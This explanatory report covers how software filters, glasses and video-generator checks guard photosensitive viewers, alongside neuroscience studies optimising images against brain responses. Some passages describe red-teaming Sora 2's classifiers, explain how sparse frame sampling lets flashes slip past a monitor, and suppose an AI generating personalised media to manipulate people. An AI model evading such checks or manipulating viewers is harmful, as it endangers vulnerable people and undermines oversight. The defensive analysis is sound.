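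Anonymous accounts may partly explain this, since police in the Eichenwald case needed records from three companies to identify one sender. Many attackers also live outside the UK, according to the Epilepsy Society, and someone who sends flashing images from abroad commits the offence only if they normally live in England, Wales or Northern Ireland. The offence does not extend to Scotland.

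## Apple's dimming filter and other corrections during playback

Screening and criminal law give little protection to someone watching images that nobody has seen before. Two people can play the same level of a video game and see different flashes. A live broadcast or a shared screen in a video call reaches viewers as it happens, and a video generator creates an interactive world as the user moves through it. Software that protects these viewers has to act on frames it has just received. In a game running at 60 frames a second, it has about 17 milliseconds before the next frame is due.

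### Testing a game while it runs

Game developers can at least check for flashes before release. Microsoft's *Xbox Accessibility Guideline 118* recommends testing every game for seizure triggers, even if it has no intentional flashing. Its limits resemble WCAG's, but flashing counts as too large once it covers about 20% of the screen.

IRIS, the open-source analyser from Electronic Arts (EA), can check a game for dangerous flashes while it is running. According to EA's instructions for the plugin, it captures the game's frames and analyses them separately so that the game does not slow down much. It plots luminance flashes and red flashes on live graphs. When it detects a problem, it saves a video from two seconds before the incident to two seconds after it, so developers can see what to fix. By December 2023, EA had used IRIS on some content in three sports games, including Madden NFL 24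 and FC 24.

IRIS does not alter the picture, and EA does not offer the tool's results as proof that a game complies with any rule. IRIS also covers only what the testers played, so only a playback filter could weaken a sequence they missed.

### How Apple's filter scores flashing

In 2023, Apple added a setting called Dim Flashing Lights to its phones, computers and television boxes, which users have to turn on themselves. Jordan and Vanderheiden write that it applies to everything on the screen, but Apple claims only that it dims "supported video content", according to a support page quoted by AppleInsider, so it may not cover games. An app can check whether the setting is on and, if so, play a version without flashes, according to Apple's developer page *Flashing lights*.

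The company published the method in Apple's *Video Flashing Reduction* (2023). The software first reduces each frame to a single number, its average luminance, on a scale where the screen's brightest white is 1. It also keeps a running average of recent frames, which stands for the level of light that the viewer's eyes have adapted to. The contrast of a frame is

c = l / a − 1,

where l is the frame's average luminance and a is the running average. A frame twice as bright as the running average has a contrast of 1, and a frame that matches it has a contrast of 0.

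The software then multiplies the last few contrast values by a set of weights and adds them up. The weights emphasize flicker at the rates people notice most. Sensitivity to flicker depends on brightness and size, so Apple prepared 105 sets of weights, one for each combination of five luminances from 0.2 to 500 cd/m², three screen sizes (roughly a watch, a phone and a laptop) and seven frame rates from 24 to 120 frames per second. Each video uses five sets, one for each luminance, and the software interpolates between their results as the picture becomes brighter or darker.

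Before interpolating, the software squares the outputs, averages the recent squares and takes the square root. Apple calls the result energy. The last quarter of a second gets half the weight in this average, so energy builds up over several flashes. Energy stays below 500 in most videos.

A formula turns the energy, e, into a risk score, q, between 0 and 100:

q = 100 × (1 − exp(−((e − 33) / 200)³)) if e is above 33, and 0 otherwise.

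The cube keeps the score low for mild flicker and makes it climb steeply after that.

A cut from a dark scene to a bright one also produces a burst of energy, but a single cut is unlikely to cause discomfort. To avoid dimming every cut, the software runs a second calculation that compares the shape of the recent contrast with the shape of the weights, ignoring how strong the contrast is. If the match stays below 1.8, the software sets the risk to zero.

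### How the score sets the dimming

The strength of the dimming, m, is half the base-10 logarithm of the risk score, with scores below 1 treated as 1. It therefore runs from 0 to 1, and a risk score of only 10 already gives half strength. The software then changes each pixel:

output = (1 − m/2) × (a + (1 − m) × (input − a)).

The inner part pulls every pixel towards the running average, which reduces contrast, and the factor in front darkens the result. The table applies Apple's default constants to four levels of energy.

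| Energy | Risk score | Strength of dimming | Share of each brightness difference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 3.7 | 0.28 | 61% |
| 150 | 18 | 0.63 | 25% |
| 200 | 44 | 0.82 | 10% |

The filter reaches full strength only during strong flashing. It then sets every pixel to the same value, half the running average, which turns the whole picture plain grey. When the flashing stops, the strength decays with a time constant of two seconds, so a fully dimmed picture takes about that long to regain half its contrast.

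Apple demonstrates the method on a three-second artificial sequence of alternating bright and dark frames. The risk score quickly reaches 100, and the flashes nearly vanish after the first few. Those first few get through because the software uses only the current and past frames, a limitation Apple acknowledges.

### Where Apple departs from the standards

The software combines rate, contrast and size into one score, so a sequence that narrowly breaks the three-flash rule may get a low score and little dimming. It does not count flashes or apply the familiar cut-offs at 20 cd/m² and 25% of the screen.

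Apple did this partly because it wanted to reduce discomfort as well as seizures, and it describes the data on what causes discomfort as "few and fragmentary". It also already had a measure of how visible flicker is, fitted to a study of people's sensitivity to contrast. Apple found that this measure roughly agreed with the results of a 2020 experiment by Gentile and Aguirre, in which observers rated how unpleasant they found a flickering field. The measure also adapts to the size and brightness of the screen, which the broadcast limits do not. The default settings assume a peak brightness of 500 cd/m² and a picture 45 degrees wide, both well above what the broadcast rules were designed for.

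Using the screen's real brightness improves on the standards. However, the visibility of flicker is a proxy for seizure risk, and Apple's paper reports no test of how well the two match in photosensitive people.

Averaging the whole frame should avoid many of the false alarms that motion causes in other tools, because a moving object or a camera pan barely changes the average. But an average can hide flashing. If a quarter of the screen changes by 100 cd/m², the average changes by only 25 cd/m², and brightening in one area partly cancels darkening in another.

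The average also contains no information about colour, so the software would detect the red and blue flicker in the Pokémon episode only through its modest change in luminance. Once dimming starts, it does weaken colour changes, because the formula acts on the red, green and blue channels alike.

### Filters tested on patients

The colour problem is serious because colour alone can have a large effect. *Removal of epileptogenic sequences from video material* (Parra, Kalitzin and colleagues, 2005) describes a Dutch team's filter that reduces the colour changes in a video but leaves its brightness and detail unchanged. The team showed 25 photosensitive patients the original Pokémon sequence and a filtered copy. On a 50-hertz television, the original caused a photoparoxysmal response across the whole brain in 56.5% of trials, and the filtered copy in 8.7%. On a 100-hertz set, the figures were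 41.3% and 4.3%.

The responses that remained on the 50-hertz set were linked to pattern sensitivity, which a colour filter would not be expected to help. A luminance filter with no colour test can miss harmful colour changes.

A Japanese filter did even better on the same material. *A comfortable brain-interface to video displays* (1999) explains the idea behind it. Recordings from monkeys suggest that most cells in the visual cortex respond best to changes at around 10 a second, whatever else they respond to, so flicker near that rate could excite many cells at once. The filter uses a mathematical model of these cells to detect flicker, then reduces the parts of the signal that change faster than 10 times a second. It adapts to the content, so it should leave calmer scenes largely unchanged.

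Nomura, Takahashi and colleagues tested an adaptive temporal filter on 11 people with photosensitive epilepsy (*A new adaptive temporal filter*, 2000). The participants watched four seconds of the Pokémon flicker on a 14-inch television from two metres away. All 11 had a photoparoxysmal response to the original, and none had one to the filtered version.

This is the most direct evidence that a filter can work, but the trial included only 11 people. If the filter failed for one patient in five, a trial of this size would still show no failures about 9% of the time. The researchers also simulated the filter on a computer, so the trial tested filtered pictures rather than a device working on live television.

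*Suppressive efficacies by adaptive temporal filtering system on photoparoxysmal response* (2002) reports on a follow-up trial with 13 patients, all of whom responded to unfiltered flickering stripes. None responded with a strong version of the filter, but six still did with a mild version, which would presumably do less damage to ordinary video. The patients saw the unfiltered, mildly filtered and strongly filtered stripes in random order, which makes it less likely that the result came from tiredness or from getting used to the pictures.

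### FFmpeg's budget of change

FFmpeg is a free program for converting and playing video, and many other programs are built on it. Since 2019 it has included a filter by the programmer Vladimir Panteleev, who consulted people with photosensitive epilepsy but did not follow any of the five sets of rules.

The code, which Panteleev has since updated in *vf_photosensitivity.c* (2019), divides each frame into an eight-by-eight grid and averages the red, green and blue values in each cell. It then adds up how much these 192 numbers have changed since the last frame it showed. The filter limits the total change over the last 30 frames, giving recent changes the most weight. If a new frame would exceed the limit, the filter blends it with the previous frame, using only as much of the new one as the limit allows. If the limit has already been reached, it repeats the previous frame.

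This design can weaken even the first flash. Suppose a video that has been still for a second cuts from black to white. The change is 192 × 255 = 48,960, and the default budget is 15,360, so the filter shows a dark grey at about 31% of the maximum stored value. On a 200 cd/m² screen, that is roughly 16 cd/m², below the usual limit of 20. If the next frame is black again, the grey hardly changes.

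The filter cannot distinguish a flash from a harmless cut. If the picture turns white and stays white, the filtered picture takes more than a second to reach white at 30 frames a second. The filter also does not correct for motion, so fast action would smear.

Working with stored values also makes the protection uneven. The same step in stored value changes luminance by 16 cd/m² when it starts from black and by about 80 cd/m² when it starts from a mid-grey, and the filter would let the first such step through unchanged.

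Frame rate causes a further problem, because the filter's 30-frame window lasts a full second at 30 frames a second but only a quarter of a second at 120. When another developer reported that the filter worked less well at high frame rates, Mahol (2019), in *[PATCH] libavfilter* dismissed these as "irrelevant corner cases" and replied that users could raise the number of frames. That alone is not enough, because the budget grows in proportion to the number of frames. At 120 frames a second, a user who raises the number from 30 to 120 gets a one-second window but allows four times as much change within it. The user would also have to cut the threshold setting to a quarter of its value, and FFmpeg's documentation of the two options does not mention this.

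### A model that learns to remove flashes

The filters described so far all follow hand-written rules. Barbu, Banda and Katz (2019), in *Deep video-to-video transformations for accessibility with an application to photosensitivity*, instead trained neural networks to remove dangerous flashes and patterns. Adding flashes to a video is much easier than removing them, so they took 200,000 short clips from YouTube, used software to add flashes and patterns, and trained the networks to recover the originals. They deliberately made some of the added flashes too weak to be dangerous, so that the networks would also learn when to leave a video unchanged.

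They then asked ordinary observers to compare clips, each 64 pixels square, side by side. When a clip contained strong added flashes, observers judged that the corrected version flashed less in 74% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the network. One network, a U-Net, visibly damaged videos that needed no correction. When observers compared the quality of an untouched clip with the U-Net's version, they chose the U-Net's version only 27% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

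The ratings show that the flashes became less noticeable, but not that the videos became safe. Barbu and colleagues also ran existing detectors on corrected versions of videos that had caused seizures. The detectors rated these versions as much less risky, but the researchers give no figures because nobody had calibrated the detectors on people. They left clinical tests to future work.

The networks would also be hard to use in a game. Two of the three process each clip forwards and backwards, so they need later frames before they can correct earlier ones. The clips were 100 frames long, or 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. When the researchers restricted the third network to 50 past frames, observers preferred the full version 75% of the time. The lack of future frames may not explain this preference, because a 50-frame version that could use future frames did even worse.

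### Delay, picture quality and protection

A filter that responds only at the third flash lets the first two reach the viewer, and it is uncertain how much this matters. The rules allow three flashes in any second, so a filter that suppressed every flash after the third could keep its output within the limits. At the rate of the Pokémon flicker, it would have a quarter of a second to react. But the experiments behind the limits did not test whether three flashes in a quick burst are as safe as three spread over a second.

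Crooks, Perks and colleagues (2024) rely on this margin in *“EpilepSee” Glasses*. Their prototype has a light sensor and a film over one lens. Once the sensor detects three flashes in less than a second, the film turns cloudy in under 10 milliseconds. They justify the wait with a 1970 study in which seizures took an average of 1.85 seconds to begin. That average is a weak basis for a safety margin because some people must have reacted sooner.

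Glasses could protect against flashes that screen filters can't block, such as those from flashing pens or sunlight through trees. The prototype is far from doing this. Its sensor takes 40 readings a second, so it cannot reliably detect more than 20 flashes a second, and clouding the lens reduced the light behind it by only a further 8%. Covering an eye with a hand worked better than the glasses in the EEG test.

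A video player could avoid the delay entirely for a film or streamed clip by examining the next second or two and starting to dim before the first flash. According to Apple's paper, its risk score can be calculated in advance and stored with a video file. A live broadcaster could hold back its signal by a second without much harm, but a game cannot, because someone playing would have to wait a second to see the result of pressing a button.

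A filter that cannot see upcoming frames can protect against the first flash only by treating every sudden change as a possible flash. FFmpeg's filter does this, which spoils ordinary cuts. Apple's filter instead tests for scene cuts, which preserves the picture but makes the filter slower to respond.

Picture quality also affects safety. People who do not know they are photosensitive need a filter that is on by default, but viewers with no reason to fear flashes will not tolerate one that keeps ruining the picture. Barbu and colleagues argue for changing the video as little as possible partly for this reason.

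FlashGuard, the detector that Pendyala compared with PEAT, has a second stage that corrects only the part of the screen that flashes, to limit the damage to the picture. It samples a 50-by-50 grid of points, darkens the flagged area and blends in the average colour of the last 15 frames. PEAT flagged 92% fewer frames across 200 risky videos after this correction. That figure does not measure how many of the videos would then pass, since a short burst among the remaining 8% of flagged frames could be enough to fail one.

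The designs with the best clinical evidence are the oldest, and they are not the ones people can now switch on:

| Design | Effect on a flash | Tests on photosensitive people |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive temporal filter | Weakens rapid changes between frames | 11 patients in 2000 and 13 in 2002 |
| Parra and colleagues' colour filter | Reduces the change in colour only | 25 patients in 2005 |
| FFmpeg's filter | Blends or repeats frames | No trial reported |
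| Learned model | Redraws the frames | None, only ratings by ordinary observers |
| Apple's filter | Flattens and darkens the whole picture | None in Apple's paper |
| FlashGuard | Darkens and smooths the flashing area | None, only PEAT's verdicts |
| Glasses | Cloud one lens after three flashes | None, only one healthy volunteer |

The work from 2024 and 2025 included no new patients. The volunteer who wore the glasses was one of the engineers, and the lens stayed cloudy throughout his test, so the EEG did not test the detector. The glasses reduced the normal rhythm that flashes evoke in any healthy brain to between 61% and 78% of its usual strength. Crooks and colleagues write that the glasses reduced photoparoxysmal responses, but they did not measure those responses.

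Researchers could test Apple's filter on patients by recording its output and showing volunteers both the recording and the original video during an EEG, as the Japanese and Dutch teams did. The recording would include the first few flashes that the filter lets through, so the trial would also measure whether those flashes affect patients.

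## Images optimised against recordings of the brain

Some neuroscientists use image generators to search for pictures that strengthen a chosen brain response, the opposite of what designers of playback filters aim to do. They want to find out what each part of the brain responds to, and some hope eventually to treat conditions such as anxiety. Their experiments also provide early evidence on whether optimisation can find generated images that evoke stronger brain responses than ordinary images do.

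### How the search works

Most of the experiments use the same loop. A generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The image gets a higher score the more closely the brain's response matches the one the researchers want. A program keeps the codes with the best scores, combines them and changes them slightly at random, and the generator turns the new codes into the next set of images. After enough rounds, the images share features that raise the score, although nobody chose those features in advance.

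The score can come from a recording of a living brain or from a computer model that predicts the recording. A recording measures the real response, but a model can score far more images than a person or animal can view in a session. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) tested one search method on artificial neurons in ways that would have been impractical with real ones. But models make mistakes, and a search can find images that the model wrongly rates highly, so the better experiments end by recording a real brain's response to the images.

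The generator also limits what a search can find. The generators in these experiments were trained mainly on photographs, so they tend to produce objects, faces and textures. They produce only still images, so none of the searches could have found a dangerous flash rate.

### Neurons in monkeys and mice

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Ponce, Xiao and colleagues ran the loop with live recordings from six macaque monkeys. Electrodes recorded single neurons or small groups of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps recognise objects. Each search began with 40 random grey textures. The monkey saw each one for a tenth of a second while the researchers counted how often the neuron fired. The program kept the ten best codes, bred 30 new ones, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

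The images became significantly more effective in 45 of 46 experiments. Firing rates rose by an average of 25 to 84 spikes a second, depending on the animal, while responses to a fixed set of reference pictures barely changed. The strongest response to an evolved image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a reference picture in 24 experiments and significantly lower in one. The other 21 showed no significant difference.

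The winning images were not always strange. One site in a monkey's brain responded best to photographs of a staff member who visited the animals every day in a mask and gown. The search had no access to those photographs, but the images it produced for that site somewhat resembled that person.

Two other teams published experiments in 2019 that used models to design the images. *Putting vision models to the test* (Trafton, 2019) describes how Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT used a computer model of the visual cortex to design images that produced very high activity in individual neurons of macaques. They could also control groups of neurons.

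The other team recorded more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice while the animals looked at thousands of photographs, and trained a model on the results overnight. It then used the model to design an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. In one mouse, the team compared these images with the most promising of 5,000 new photographs. Of the 150 neurons, 102 responded more strongly to the designed image, and the difference was statistically significant for 62 of them. Another 11 neurons responded significantly more strongly to the photograph. The designed images often closely resembled small patches of the best photographs.

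So for many individual neurons, a search can find an image that evokes a stronger response than ordinary images do. This is not dangerous in itself, because a seizure involves a large area of cortex and most of these searches targeted one neuron or a small group.

### Brain regions in people

Researchers rarely have a reason to put electrodes into a healthy person's brain, so most of the experiments on humans use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood flow, which follow the combined activity of very large numbers of neurons.

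Neuroscience News' *AI-Enhanced Imaging* describes a 2023 study by Zijin Gu and colleagues at Cornell University. They trained a model on existing photographs and brain scans of people who had viewed them, then used it to select photographs and generate new images predicted to activate particular visual regions as strongly as possible. In six volunteers, both kinds of image activated the target regions more than images predicted to have an average effect.

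The generated images outperformed the best photographs in only two regions, one that responds to faces and one that responds to bodies. Generated images worked better when the team designed them for one volunteer rather than for people in general.

In *Designing salient, naturalistic “super-stimuli” with deep generative models*, Mukherjee, Parashar and colleagues (2024) asked whether such images also affect behaviour. They optimised images for two visual regions, V1v and hV4. In scans of five people, each set produced more activity than the other in roughly the part of the brain it was meant for. Ten people then took a memory test in which they pressed a button whenever a picture matched the one two places earlier. Their recall was better with the images optimised for hV4 than with control images from the same starting points, but the images optimised for V1v made no detectable difference.

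The same study is an early example of optimisation under a constraint. Without one, the images gradually stopped looking like the objects they were supposed to show. Mukherjee and colleagues added an object-recognition program and required each image to score at least 80% confidence for the intended category. Images that scored lower were corrected, and the predicted brain response could still rise under this constraint.

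Some of the Cornell researchers later targeted the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion and is not mainly visual. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for images predicted to make some brain regions more active and others less, in any combination. The researchers started with 65 photographs that should have had almost no effect on the amygdala, and altered each one to raise its predicted activity and, separately, to lower it. They chose the final images using a second model that took no part in the search, which made it less likely that the predicted effects came only from the first model's mistakes.

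The team scanned seven new volunteers and excluded one who had moved too much. The images designed to raise amygdala activity produced clearly more of it than their starting photographs did, but no more than the 65 photographs that the model ranked highest out of 72,000 (p = 0.87). The images designed to lower activity produced slightly less than their starting photographs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

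Most of the images that raised amygdala activity showed faces with strong expressions, including smiles and open mouths. Few people would call a smiling face harmful, so a strong response in a part of the brain involved in emotion is not evidence of harm. A strong response in the visual cortex is not evidence of harm either, because smoothly drifting stripes cause a large rise in blood flow there without provoking seizures.

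The advantage of generated images over the best ordinary ones seems to shrink as the target grows. It appeared in many single neurons and a few visual regions, but was not measurable in the amygdala. The methods differ too much for a firm conclusion, however. Ponce and colleagues could correct the search with new recordings in every round, whereas the fMRI teams relied on a model and tested only the finished images. A small advantage could also go unnoticed with six volunteers.

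### MindPilot and live EEG

EEG suits the loop better than fMRI because it is cheaper and faster. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) used EEG to steer an image generator towards a target response, such as the response to a particular picture, rather than the strongest possible response. The score was the similarity between features of the evoked and target responses.

Much of their evidence comes from simulations in which a model predicted the EEG. In one simulation, the guided images reached a similarity of 0.546 to the target response, where 1 would be a perfect match. Images chosen without guidance reached 0.524, so the gain was small. The guided images looked noticeably more like the target picture, with a similarity of 0.71 against 0.57, even though the search used only the target's EEG features.

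In the live test, ten volunteers each memorised a target picture for a minute and then looked at other pictures for five seconds each. Their EEG steered the choice of the next pictures. Over ten rounds, the volunteers rated the pictures as more and more similar to the target. Li and colleagues checked whether the EEG scores agreed with these ratings, but left out four of the ten volunteers because of poor recordings. The study's records give no numerical threshold for exclusion. The test is modest evidence that live EEG can guide a generator.

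A separate experiment tried to improve the volunteers' mood, using their own ratings rather than EEG to guide the search. The average rating of the pictures rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy), but this does not show control of emotion through brain signals.

### Fear ratings and skin conductance

In *Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience*, Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2024) compared the two kinds of signal directly. They showed 20 people generated pictures of animals and tried to make the pictures more frightening. In one condition, each picture's score was the viewer's own fear rating on a ten-point scale. In another, it was skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and is often used as a bodily sign of fear. A control condition used random scores. Each search lasted ten rounds of eight pictures.

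By the last three rounds, the pictures evolved using fear ratings scored 1.67 points higher for fear than the control pictures. The pictures evolved using skin conductance differed from the control by only 0.05 points, which could easily be chance. Yet both searches mostly ended with insects, while the control search tended to end with mammals. Skin conductance seems to have led the search to the right kind of animal without the qualities that made it frightening.

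Valevicius and colleagues do not report whether skin conductance itself rose. If it did, their result shows that optimising a bodily signal need not produce the experience that the signal stands for. Otherwise, the signal may have been too noisy for the search to make progress in 80 pictures.

The experiment also shows how weak a search on human responses can be. When the researchers let the generator's code vary freely, the pictures did not settle on any category. The search settled only when they restricted it to 80 dimensions that described animals, and it then took about six rounds.

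### What protected the volunteers

The safety measures these teams describe mostly concern consent. Li and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee and written consent from every volunteer, all of whom could withdraw at any time. They do not mention screening volunteers for photosensitivity or checking the generated images against limits on flashes or patterns, either in their ethics statement or in their account of the procedure. The volunteers' average age was 21, within the range in which photosensitivity is most common. Chen and colleagues do not mention screening or image checks in their account of the scanner experiment either. Both teams may have asked about epilepsy without reporting it.

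The slow pace of the displays gave some protection. Chen and colleagues showed each image for two seconds and then a blank for one, so there was at most one flash every three seconds. Li and colleagues showed images for two or five seconds. The monkeys saw three to five images a second, which could exceed the usual limit on flash rate, but each image was only three degrees wide, so it covered less than half the area that WCAG allows to flash.

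Static patterns are a more realistic concern. Two seconds is well over the half-second after which the American consensus treats bold stripes as a possible hazard. Chen and colleagues found that images optimised for the primary visual cortex developed fine, high-contrast textures and edges, and Mukherjee and colleagues showed people similar textured images. A texture is usually less risky than regular stripes, but optimising for activity in this region does nothing to exclude stripes. Running a pattern check on every image before anyone sees it would take little effort.

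The lack of reported seizures is not reassuring, because the human experiments had at most 58 volunteers in total. At the usual rate of photosensitive epilepsy, a random group of that size has only about a 1.4% chance of including anyone with the condition.

None of these teams tried to cause seizures or used the photoparoxysmal response as a score, although others may have. Of the earlier work that Li and colleagues cite, the closest to the hazard is the VEP Booster, a 2024 system that uses flickering images to alter the EEG. Altering the EEG is still a different aim from causing a seizure, because flicker also alters the EEG of healthy people.

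### From seizures to other harmful images

In online discussions of AI safety, people sometimes cite photosensitive epilepsy as evidence of a much broader danger. They argue that flashing lights prove some inputs can make the brain fail. Nobody designed this weakness, and TV Tokyo discovered its scale only by accident. People have seen a tiny fraction of all possible images, while a generator can try enormous numbers of new ones, and optimisation will select those with the largest effect. They conclude that stronger optimisation might find other inputs that make the brain fail, perhaps in far more than 1 person in 4,000.

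The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has a similar worry, based on adversarial images rather than seizures. These are pictures with small changes calculated to make a computer vision program misidentify them. His talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023) described an experiment in which people saw two pictures and had to choose the one that looked more like a cat. Neither showed a cat. The researchers had altered one picture so that vision programs would identify it as a cat, and the other so that they would identify it as a truck. Even very small changes biased people's choices by 2 to 3%, and larger changes had a larger effect.

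In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) fears this could lead to a system that generates text, sound and video for one particular person, using a record of what that person has responded to before. The system's owner might want to sell a product, promote a political cause or keep people using an app. Social media programs, he writes, already hold his attention for hours just by choosing among existing posts.

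The experiment supports this fear only weakly. The viewers had no good reason to choose either picture, so a slight influence could decide their choice, and the choice had no consequences. Making someone buy a product or change a political opinion is a very different task. But the researchers optimised the changes against computer programs, without measuring human responses. A search that learned from people might produce stronger effects, and Gu and colleagues' results suggest that tailoring images to one person strengthens their effect on the brain.

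Seizures are poor evidence that images can exert this kind of targeted control. A seizure is a breakdown, whereas an image that steered a decision would have to leave the brain working normally and change one outcome in a particular direction. Similarly, a loud enough noise can damage anyone's hearing, but that doesn't show that some sound could make people vote for a certain candidate. The inputs that cause seizures are also crude, and most people's brains can cope with them.

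The optimisation experiments fit this reply fairly well. Searches for strong responses mostly led to faces, bodies, textures and insects, and found no new class of harmful image. But they were very unlikely to find one, because the generators had been trained on ordinary pictures and the searches that used live human responses were short. A large video platform could collect responses from millions of viewers, and its generator could vary movement and timing as well as content.

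The reply also does not address accidental harm. The animators of the Pokémon episode were trying to make a scene stand out, not to control anyone. A generator that gets a higher score for stronger reactions could do the same kind of harm without a precise model of the brain. This claim is more modest than the one about breaking or controlling minds in general, and the history of photosensitive epilepsy supports it much better.

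Sohl-Dickstein proposes a tool that detects material with abnormal effects on behaviour or emotion, and a filter that rewrites material to remove the manipulation and keep the information. Both resemble the technical defences against flashing images but would be much harder to build. Software can measure the luminance, area and rate of flashes in the video itself, but nobody has a comparable measure of manipulation.

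Such defences might also need to cover images optimised against ratings, not only those optimised against brain recordings. In the experiments that tried to change how people felt, the searches that clearly succeeded used ratings, which are far easier to collect than an EEG or a brain scan.

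## Sora 2, Genie 4 and the checks on generated video

Companies that offer video generators already check their output for violence, sexual content and other harmful material. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes one set of these checks and gives error rates. OpenAI released Sora 2, which turned text into video with sound, in September 2025. The Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

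### The checks on Sora 2

The first check came before Sora generated anything. Classifiers, programs trained to sort material into categories, examined the user's text and images and blocked requests that seemed to break OpenAI's policies. This check works only if the request reveals what the video will contain.

Once Sora had generated a video, more classifiers examined its frames, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. The last layer was a reasoning monitor, a model OpenAI had trained to apply its content policies to pictures as well as text. This monitor could block a video whose prompt had passed the earlier check.

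OpenAI tested the system with thousands of prompts that testers had designed to produce harmful videos. A version of the model without the usual refusals generated the videos, so the results measure the filters alone.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked (recall) | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
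| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The filters missed about 1 in 20 of the violent videos but only 1 in 300 of those about self-harm, though they also blocked more harmless material in the self-harm category than in any other. The testers were trying to defeat the system, so these rates do not measure how often ordinary users received a harmful video.

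None of the six categories covers flashing, and neither do the topics OpenAI lists for its outside testers. OpenAI's policies did ban content "intended to incite violence or the suffering of others", which might cover a video made to cause a seizure but would not cover one that flashed by accident. OpenAI also applied stricter thresholds to users who might be under 18, but these help only if the checks measure flashing.

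### Why separate frames are not enough

Adding flashing as a seventh category would achieve little if the classifiers judged each frame separately, because a flash is a change between frames. In a strobe-lit scene, a bright frame and a dark frame each look ordinary, and neither shows how quickly one follows the other. A classifier could recognise a dance floor and flag flashing as likely, but it couldn't tell a safe nightclub scene from a hazardous one.

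Stationary stripes are easier to detect because a single frame contains the whole pattern. Software needs later frames only to measure how long the pattern stays on screen.

OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it checked Sora's output "across multiple video frames". The monitor may therefore have compared frames with one another, but OpenAI does not give the interval between them, and a long interval can hide flashes. A video at 24 frames a second that alternates between dark and bright on every frame flashes 12 times a second. Software that examines every second frame receives only bright frames or only dark ones, so the picture appears steady. If it examines every fifth frame, it detects 2.4 flashes a second, which is within the usual limit.

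A reliable check has to use every frame, at the playback rate the viewer will see. Each flash has two states, so seven or eight frames a second are enough to count flashes up to the limit of three a second, but faster flashes can look slow or disappear, an effect that engineers call aliasing. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. Running all of them through a large reasoning model could be expensive, but a screening tool needs only simple arithmetic on each one.

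### What other developers publish

Google's *Veo*, a safety report on the older generator Veo 2, separates deliberate misuse from failures "through benign use", in which an innocent request produces something harmful. Its example is a request for a video of a civil conflict that produces extreme gore. Accidental flashing would also fit this second category, but the report does not mention flashing or photosensitivity. Google tested Veo 2 for child sexual abuse, hate speech, harassment, misinformation, sexual material and violence, and found few violations with its filters on.

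*Get started with Project Genie*, Google's help page for a website where subscribers explore generated worlds, lists several known faults but has no photosensitivity warning. Google's FAQ for the site doesn't have one either. Users must be at least 18, which excludes many, but not all, of the people most at risk.

Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) comes closest to the subject. It announces a model that generates the screens of apps and websites, and it lists accessibility among the problems Runway has yet to solve, but its examples are screen readers and the software connections that such aids rely on.

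These public documents do not mention a check, but one may still exist. Companies do not necessarily publish every filter they run, and Google refers to safety policies that it applies across its models. The documents come from only three companies, so they do not show what Meta, ByteDance or Kuaishou do. Still, a photosensitive person cannot learn from these documents whether a generator is safe to use.

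Pendyala noted that most video platforms do not enforce the flashing limits, so a check inside the generator may be the only one a clip goes through. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists YouTube among the places where people can use the company's newer video model.

### Flashing that nobody intended

Someone who asks for a video of a thunderstorm, a nightclub or an ambulance at night is asking for flashing light, though not for a hazard. A filter that checks only prompts would not catch a request for a drive at sunset along a road with trees five metres apart. But a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would pass between five and six trees a second, and the sun would flicker at the same rate. The sample prompts on Google DeepMind's page for Genie 4, its newest world generator, include electric sparks and streetlights streaking past a motorcycle. The resulting videos may not break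 any limit, but scenes with changing light are clearly normal requests.

A generator can also copy flashing from its training videos. Google filtered Veo 2's training videos for safety and quality but does not say in its report whether the filters removed strobe effects. It found that Veo 2 tended to produce cinematic footage with camera cuts. A video would need seven cuts between dark and bright scenes in one second to break most of the rules, so ordinary film editing is not much of a concern, though music videos and trailers come closer to that rate.

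Flashing can also result from a technical fault. Veo 2 removes noise step by step from a version of the video that is compressed in both time and space. If each compressed unit held four frames and the software that unpacked them always made the first one too bright, a video at 24 frames a second would pulse six times a second, twice the usual limit. This fault is hypothetical, and it would be hazardous only if the pulse were strong enough and covered enough of the screen.

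Runway acknowledges that small errors build up in models that generate one frame after another, because each frame depends on earlier ones. In Project Genie, a known fault is that the picture sometimes gets darker over time. Slow darkening is not a flash, but correcting it with a sudden jump in brightness would add a transition.

Most of these faults are probably harmless. Generated grass or hair can shimmer, but the changes are small and neighbouring points change in different directions, as in television static. A fault that made the whole picture brighten and then darken would be more worrying.

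There seems to be no published estimate of how often generated videos exceed the limits. A researcher could easily produce one by generating 3,000 clips from ordinary prompts and running them through a screening tool. If none failed, the true rate for such prompts would very probably be below 1 in 1,000.

Reports so far are mainly anecdotal. In one online post, a user reported that an AI filter on YouTube was making some videos flicker on certain devices without their creators' knowledge. The post gives no flash rate, luminance or area, so it is a lead to verify rather than evidence of a hazard. One way to check it is to record the video on an affected device, then test both the recording and the creator's original file. If only the recording failed, the flashes must have been added after the upload, though the device might have added them rather than the filter.

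### What flicker benchmarks measure

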